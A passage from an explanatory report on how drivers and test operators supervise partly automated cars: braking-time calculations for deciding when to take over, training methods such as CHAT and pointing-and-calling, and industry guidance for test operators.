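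Practice in a simulator could correct the feeling that there is always time to take over, which a lecture can't do. Drivers who wait for the simulated car to brake, and crash into a stopped vehicle, learn how little time there can be. The simulated car would first have to brake properly several times, so that the driver gets used to relying on it, and then fail to respond to a vehicle revealed by a lane change. The instructor could replay the last few seconds and show the driver when braking would still have prevented the crash. If every exercise ended in a failure, drivers would learn to expect failures in the simulator and might not expect them anywhere else.

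A failure staged in a simulator also persuades owners only if they believe their real car would behave the same way, and after three hundred successful stops they may well not believe it. Seeing their own car miss a stopped vehicle once would prove that it can. Recordings of the same model failing on a real road would be harder to dismiss than a simulation.

### Forgetting and software updates

Both Merriman studies tested people immediately after training, and the Massachusetts and Virginia Tech researchers also trained and tested people in a single visit. The measured effects are therefore close to the best this training could achieve. Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers tend to forget limitations they never meet, and the limitations most worth teaching are ones drivers rarely meet. Merriman and colleagues expect people to remember more from the videos than from the manual, because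 answering questions takes more thought than reading. They cite a study by Minnick and colleagues suggesting that people retain more from active learning after a month. Merriman and colleagues did not test this with their own training, and a month is short compared with the years an owner may drive before the car misses an obstacle.

Software updates can make a lesson wrong even if the driver remembers it perfectly. Merriman and colleagues point out that trainers could keep the same method and replace the clips, for example if cars began to handle glare but had trouble with a certain road sign. Somebody would still have to make the new clips and persuade owners to watch them. An owner who hasn't heard that the car now brakes for stationary vehicles will brake unnecessarily early, which does little harm. The greater danger is an update that makes the car worse at detecting something, because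 owners who don't know about it will go on expecting the car to brake, as it has done many times before. The advice not to wait for the car remains true after either update.

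## How can a supervisor check whether the car is responding in time?

How long supervising drivers can safely wait for the car to brake depends on their speed, how hard the car normally brakes, and how quickly they can react once they stop waiting.

### The time between the car's braking point and the driver's

At 70 mph, a car covers 31.3 meters every second. If it brakes for stopped vehicles at a fairly gentle 3 m/s², its stopping distance (its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration) is 163 meters. It must therefore start braking at least 163 meters from the obstacle, which is 5.2 seconds away at that speed.

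The driver can brake harder, at about 8 m/s² on a dry road, and then needs only 61 meters to stop. But if 1.5 seconds pass between deciding to brake and braking hard, the car travels another 47 meters, so the driver must decide to brake at least 108 meters before the obstacle.

That leaves the driver 55 meters, or 1.8 seconds, to notice that the car should have started slowing and hasn't. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react must decide by 139 meters and has only about 0.8 seconds to notice.

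In general, the time available for checking is (*v*/2) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) − *r*, where *v* is the speed, *a* is the car's usual deceleration, *b* is the driver's, and *r* is the driver's reaction time. At 70 mph, with a driver who brakes at 8 m/s², the formula gives these results:

| Car's usual braking | Car must start braking by | Time to check, 1.5 s reaction | Time to check, 2.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
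| 2 m/s² | 245 m | 4.4 s | 3.4 s |
| 3 m/s² | 163 m | 1.8 s | 0.8 s |
| 4 m/s² | 122 m | 0.5 s | None |
| 5 m/s² | 98 m | None | None |

A car that brakes early and gently gives its supervisor time to check it. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can start braking 98 meters from the obstacle and still stop in time, but even the quicker driver would have to decide to brake 10 meters earlier. A supervisor who waits to see whether that car will brake can no longer stop in time if it doesn't.

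Driving more slowly leaves the driver less time to check, because stopping distances shrink while reaction time stays the same. At 45 mph, with the car braking at 3 m/s², the quicker driver has only 0.6 seconds.

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the driver has already seen the obstacle and knows how far away it is. People can't measure 163 meters through a windshield, and a driver who misjudges that distance by 20% is off by 33 meters. The car covers 33 meters in about a second, which is more than half of the 1.8 seconds.

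When a vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped car three seconds away, the driver has no time to check whether their own car is responding. At 70 mph, the stopped car is 94 meters away, and the driver needs 108 meters to stop. Unless there is room to steer around it, a driver who decides to brake immediately still hits it at about 34 mph, and one who waits another second for their own car to respond hits it at about 60 mph.

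### A rule for when to stop waiting

A supervisor could follow a fixed rule of taking over if the car has not begun to slow before a set point. The Volvo drivers who saw the object early and waited had no such deadline. With one, they would have known when to stop waiting. The rule works whether the car has failed to detect the obstacle or has detected it but not responded.

The rule causes some needless takeovers, because cars don't always start braking at the same distance. In an invented example, a car starts braking about 163 meters from a stopped vehicle on average, with a standard deviation of 25 meters. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can set the takeover point at 110 meters. In about 1.7% of the stops the car would have handled properly, it will not have started braking by that point, and the driver will take over needlessly. If the car misses one stopped vehicle in 500, that comes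 to eight or nine needless takeovers for each necessary one.

A driver who needs 2.5 seconds has to set the takeover point at about 140 meters, and will take over needlessly in 18% of stops, or about 90 times for each real miss. The drivers who most need an early takeover point will therefore find most often that they didn't need to take over, and may well stop following the rule.

An owner may not mind a needless takeover, since it usually involves only braking a little early and switching the automation back on. When a test operator takes over needlessly, the employer also loses a direct observation of what the software would have done.

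A driver who follows the rule perfectly can still crash if the car begins to slow but doesn't slow enough. If a car at 70 mph starts braking at 163 meters but only at 1 m/s², it reaches the stopped vehicle at 57 mph. The driver has to keep checking that the car is slowing enough to stop in time, which is harder to judge than whether it has started to slow. The rule also doesn't help a driver who hasn't seen the obstacle.

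Drivers can gain some time to check the car's response, without taking over, by placing a foot over the brake as soon as a stopped vehicle appears. If this cuts their reaction time from 1.5 seconds to 1.0, they have 2.3 seconds for checking at 70 mph instead of 1.8. It may not help much, though, because in the Volvo experiments being ready to act didn't help drivers who had not yet decided to act.

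A driver who knows about a fixed limit, such as the Mach-E's 65 mph rule, has nothing to wait for above that speed.

### Check, assess, take over

Researchers at the University of Nottingham developed a checking routine for drivers of automated cars and tested it in a simulator. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, call it CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover," and describe three steps:

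1. **Check** yourself, then check for hazards, all the mirrors and the blind spot.
2. **Assess** your position, the road, the situation and what you will have to do next.
3. **Take over** the controls.

They designed it for Level 3 cars, and the routine starts with a take-over request, so it was not meant for silent failures.

The experiment compared two kinds of 15-minute training. Eleven drivers worked through a narrated presentation on automation, the driver's role and the CHAT routine. Thirteen read a manual based on one for a car already on sale. All then drove in the simulator for about 20 minutes. The automation was on for about ten of those minutes, during which they could use their phones or read. The car gave them 60 seconds' notice to take over before they had to change lanes and leave the highway.

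| | CHAT training | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks while the automation was on | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the request and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Time from the request to the first look at the road or a mirror | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Drivers who saw a car tailgating them | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

The tailgating car is the most useful part of this evidence, because whether drivers noticed it measures the aim of the training more directly than counting their glances does. The car was visible in the mirrors for the whole minute, but one driver who had read the manual looked in the mirror and didn't notice it. A mirror check alone therefore doesn't show that a driver has taken in what is there.

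In the ten seconds after taking over, CHAT-trained drivers did not differ significantly from drivers without the training in how steadily they kept their lane or how close they came to other vehicles. They did wait about two seconds longer between their last mirror check and changing lanes, which the researchers interpret as caution.

The comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the routine, because the presentation also covered why automation makes people inattentive and what can result. The routine includes looking behind the car, which is where the hazard was, and nothing blocked the lane ahead.

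Checking the mirrors and blind spot before braking is the wrong order when the car has missed a stopped vehicle. The CHAT-trained drivers took an average of 7.3 seconds just to look up, and a car at 70 mph covers 228 meters in that time. A supervisor who is already watching the road would be quicker, but the mirror and blind spot checks could still use up the whole 1.8 seconds.

Supervisors could check their surroundings earlier, while nothing is wrong. A driver who already knows that the next lane is empty can steer around a stopped car without first looking for a gap. The Nottingham training also told drivers to keep track of their surroundings while the automation was on, and the larger number of mirror checks suggests that they did.

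It is unclear how long the habit would last, because the CHAT experiment involved only a single visit. In an earlier study by the Nottingham group, people used a simulated Level 3 car for a week. *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019) reports that their trust rose over the week, even though the car made an unexpected emergency handover on the fourth day. Shaw and colleagues add that, as the week went on, these drivers put less effort into rebuilding their awareness and stayed with their phones and books for longer after each request. They hadn't had the CHAT training, but they had received specific instructions about their role.

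### Describing hazards aloud

Driving instructors sometimes ask people to describe hazards aloud as they drive. A supervisor could do the same and add how the car is responding to each one, for example "stopped van, our lane, not slowing." This requires the supervisor to look at the van and judge the car's response, a check that the waiting Volvo drivers seem to have made too late.

In the Nottingham training, learners saw a traffic scene from above and looked for what they would need to check. A narrator then gave an expert commentary explaining which vehicles mattered and why. Because learners only listened to the commentary, the experiment doesn't show whether drivers supervise better when they give it themselves.

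Speaking also takes time and attention. The sentence about the van takes about two seconds to say, longer than the time available for checking in the main example, so the supervisor would have to start speaking when the van comes into view. Talking might also slow the supervisor's response. In the steering-failure experiment by Mole and colleagues, counting letters affected when drivers took over, although describing the road, unlike counting letters, is relevant to the task.

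### Pointing and calling

Japanese railway workers use a more formal version of this. They point at whatever they are checking, such as a signal, and call out its state, so that they check it deliberately rather than absentmindedly.

The usual figure for the effect of pointing and calling comes from a 1994 study by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. According to The Japan Times (2008), people doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions with no special precautions and 0.38 when they both pointed and called, a reduction of 84%. Pointing alone or calling alone helped less.

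The method is unlikely to reduce missed obstacles as much, because it helps people carry out a check they already know they have to make, and helps much less with finding something unexpected. A train driver knows that there is a signal to check and what states it can be in, whereas a supervising driver doesn't know whether or where there will be a stopped van, and can't point at something they haven't noticed.

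Calling out the car's response may suit the later part of the supervisor's task, when the supervisor has seen a stopped vehicle and needs to check whether the car is "slowing" or "not slowing". But a supervisor who has correctly called "slowing" several hundred times may begin to say it from habit.

In *Driver's Fixation Analysis when Taking Over Highly Autonomous Driving*, Fujisawa, Sano and colleagues in Japan had drivers in a simulator point and call as they took over from the automation. The drivers' gaze covered a wider area than in an ordinary takeover, and both their ratings of safety and measures of their driving improved.

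Like the CHAT experiment, this one concerned a planned change of control. A wide gaze helps a driver who has just put down a phone and needs to know what is around the car. But when the car has missed something in its own lane, the supervisor has to keep looking ahead and decide what to do, so a wider gaze could be a disadvantage. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pointing and calling, a method borrowed from railways, helps with silent failures.

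### Guidance for test operators

An employer can require a routine, rehearse it with staff and check whether they follow it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for employers who test automated vehicles on public roads (AVSC, 2019). It covers in-vehicle operators of Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles and summarizes their work as anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle when one happens.

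SAE (2020) revised its own guidance, J3018, to incorporate the consortium's recommendations and to turn it from an information report into a recommended practice. The revised version, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, also covers Level 3 but not remote operators. Neither document covers an employee who supervises an unfinished Level 2 system, though the job is much the same.

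The consortium's document defines the test driver as someone who can brake, accelerate, steer and select a gear from inside the vehicle. A safety monitor who rides in the passenger seat of a robotaxi, without a wheel or pedals, apparently doesn't meet this definition. A monitor with only a stop button can't do most of these things, and so can't steer around a stopped car when it is too late to brake.

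The British equivalent is PAS 1884, *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (2021), from BSI, the national standards body. It gives guidance on selecting and training operators, and makes the organization running the trial responsible for keeping their skills up to date through tests and refresher training.

### Selecting operators and staging failures

AVSC recommends hiring people with at least three years' driving experience and no serious violations in the past three years, and screening them for drugs. It also recommends interviews and questionnaires to find people who are interested in the technology but "not naively confident of performance and reliability." An operator should expect the vehicle to fail and should not relax even after it has succeeded many times.

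This advice targets the right error, but an interview is a poor way to detect it. An applicant can answer general questions correctly and still expect the car to stop for a particular van, as many drivers in the AAA Foundation experiment did.

The consortium's training provides a better test. Operators begin in a classroom, where they learn what each kind of sensor does well and badly. They also practice emergency maneuvers on a closed course, driving manually. Next, they supervise the automated vehicle on the course as it handles scripted situations whose outcome the trainers know. The trainers then introduce faults and situations the vehicle can't handle, so the operator has to intervene. Operators must pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before they work on public roads.

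The document rules out injecting faults on public roads, which is sensible because a late response could kill someone. But operators may then expect failures only on the closed course, just as drivers who practise in a simulator may expect them only there. A trainer could make a drill less predictable by copying the Volvo experiments. The operator would think the exercise was routine, and the vehicle would perform faultlessly for half an hour before failing to respond to a dummy car.

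Like the car's own clean record, passing a few such drills proves little about rare lapses. An operator who responds in time in all of 20 drills could still fail in as many as 14% of similar events, at the 95% confidence level. Drills are therefore more useful for identifying operators who wait too long than for confirming that an operator reliably responds in time.

The operator's takeover controls also have to work. The blog post *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) argues that these controls, including the emergency stop button, should meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety-critical electronics, even though the rest of a test vehicle is unfinished. In the Delft experiment, some drivers noticed the obstacle in time but couldn't get control back from the automation.

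### Two people in the car

AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle for early-stage testing, so that the operator can concentrate on safety while a co-driver helps monitor the system. They should divide the work clearly, but either may raise any concern. AVSC also says they should tell each other about things such as objects, road conditions and the state of the system.

If the co-driver has a screen showing what the software has detected, the two can use these call-outs to check whether the car has detected an obstacle. For example, the operator sees a van and says "stopped van, our lane," and the co-driver looks at the screen and answers "tracked" or "not tracked." The operator can then compare the display with the road without looking away from the road, which overcomes one of the main weaknesses of a detection display. The consortium doesn't prescribe this exchange, but its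 list of topics allows for it.

If the exchange takes three seconds, a car at 70 mph covers 94 meters before it ends. To finish by the 108-meter point, the operator has to call out the van at about 202 meters, when it is six and a half seconds away. If there is no answer by that point, the operator should take over.

The operator must not wait to take over because the co-driver says "tracked", since software can track an object without braking for it, as Uber's did in Tempe. If the screen shows whether the software plans to stop, that is a more useful answer for the co-driver to give. The operator could also come to rely on the co-driver as drivers rely on the car, so the co-driver's answer should only make the operator take over sooner.

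A company that later removes the co-driver loses this check just as the remaining operator's job gets harder. The consortium recommends two people specifically for early-stage testing, but also notes that operators have to stay vigilant for longer as the technology improves and failures become rarer. PAS 1884 is less helpful for the second role because it does not cover the test engineer's work, according to BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*.

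### Breaks, shift limits and fitness to resume

The consortium suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated operation, adjusted for difficult roads, the maturity of the software and how rested the operator is. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for this job, so it refers employers to US limits for other transport workers, such as eight or nine hours of flight time for pilots, 11 hours of driving for truck drivers carrying cargo, and 12 hours for train crews.

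These limits may prevent exhaustion, but an operator can become less alert long before reaching them. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles: Hazard Detection Failures Are a Matter of Time* (2018) found that people get worse at spotting hazards the longer they monitor an automated car. A break could restore attention without changing what the operator expects the car to do.

Before a trip, the support team should check that the crew are rested and unaffected by medication or other substances. Any change to the crew, the vehicle or the trip restarts the pre-trip procedure. An operator who has been away from testing for a long time may need full or partial retraining, but the consortium leaves each company to decide how long an absence calls for it.

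Because the software keeps changing, the pre-trip briefing should also cover every update since the crew's last test, along with the vehicle's known limitations.

### Checking the car or checking the operator

Many of these procedures check whether the operator is fit and attentive. That matters because an inattentive operator can't check anything, but the procedures could work perfectly and still not reveal that the car had missed a van.

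| Procedure | What it checks about the operator | What it checks about the car |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests, breaks and shift limits | Fitness for work | Nothing |
| Driver monitoring | Direction of gaze, head position, hands | Nothing |
| CHAT routine | Awareness of surroundings before taking over | Nothing directly |
| Staged failures | Whether the operator intervenes in time | Nothing new, since the trainers arrange the failure |
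| Briefing on known limitations | Nothing, unless a test follows | Misses that engineers already know about |
| Takeover at a set point | Whether the operator acts by the deadline | Whether it has begun to slow |
| Call-outs checked against a detection screen | Whether the operator has seen the obstacle | Whether it has detected the obstacle |
| Review after the trip | Late or missing interventions | Misses and late detections, after the event |

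Only the set-point rule and the call-outs let the operator check the car's response while there may still be time to act, and both require the operator to see the obstacle first.

A company could also follow a long list of procedures without learning whether its operators prevent collisions. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* recommends that every company follow SAE's J3018 guidance, but criticizes it for putting too little emphasis on measuring whether the operator actually reduces the risk, as though good training guaranteed a good result. Another British specification, BSI's PAS 1881, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, comes closer to requiring that result. It calls for operators who can intervene well enough "to be relied upon as a safety mitigation," including in emergencies.

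The employer could use the braking calculation to measure this without waiting for a crash. For every stopped vehicle in the car's lane, the employer can work out the last point at which the operator could have decided to brake, and compare it with the points at which the car and the operator acted.

Suppose an operator approaches 200 stopped vehicles in a month, and in ten cases the car starts to brake only after the last point at which the operator could take over and still stop in time. If the operator had already taken over in nine of the ten, the supervision is working. If the operator had taken over in only two, nobody could have prevented a collision in the other eight had the car failed to brake. The car did brake each time, so there was no collision, and a gaze camera might have rated the operator attentive throughout.

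The result depends on the reaction time the employer assumes, and it doesn't account for cases where the operator could have steered around the vehicle. The employer also needs to know where each stopped vehicle was. The software's log may leave out vehicles the software missed, so reviewers would have to find those on the video.
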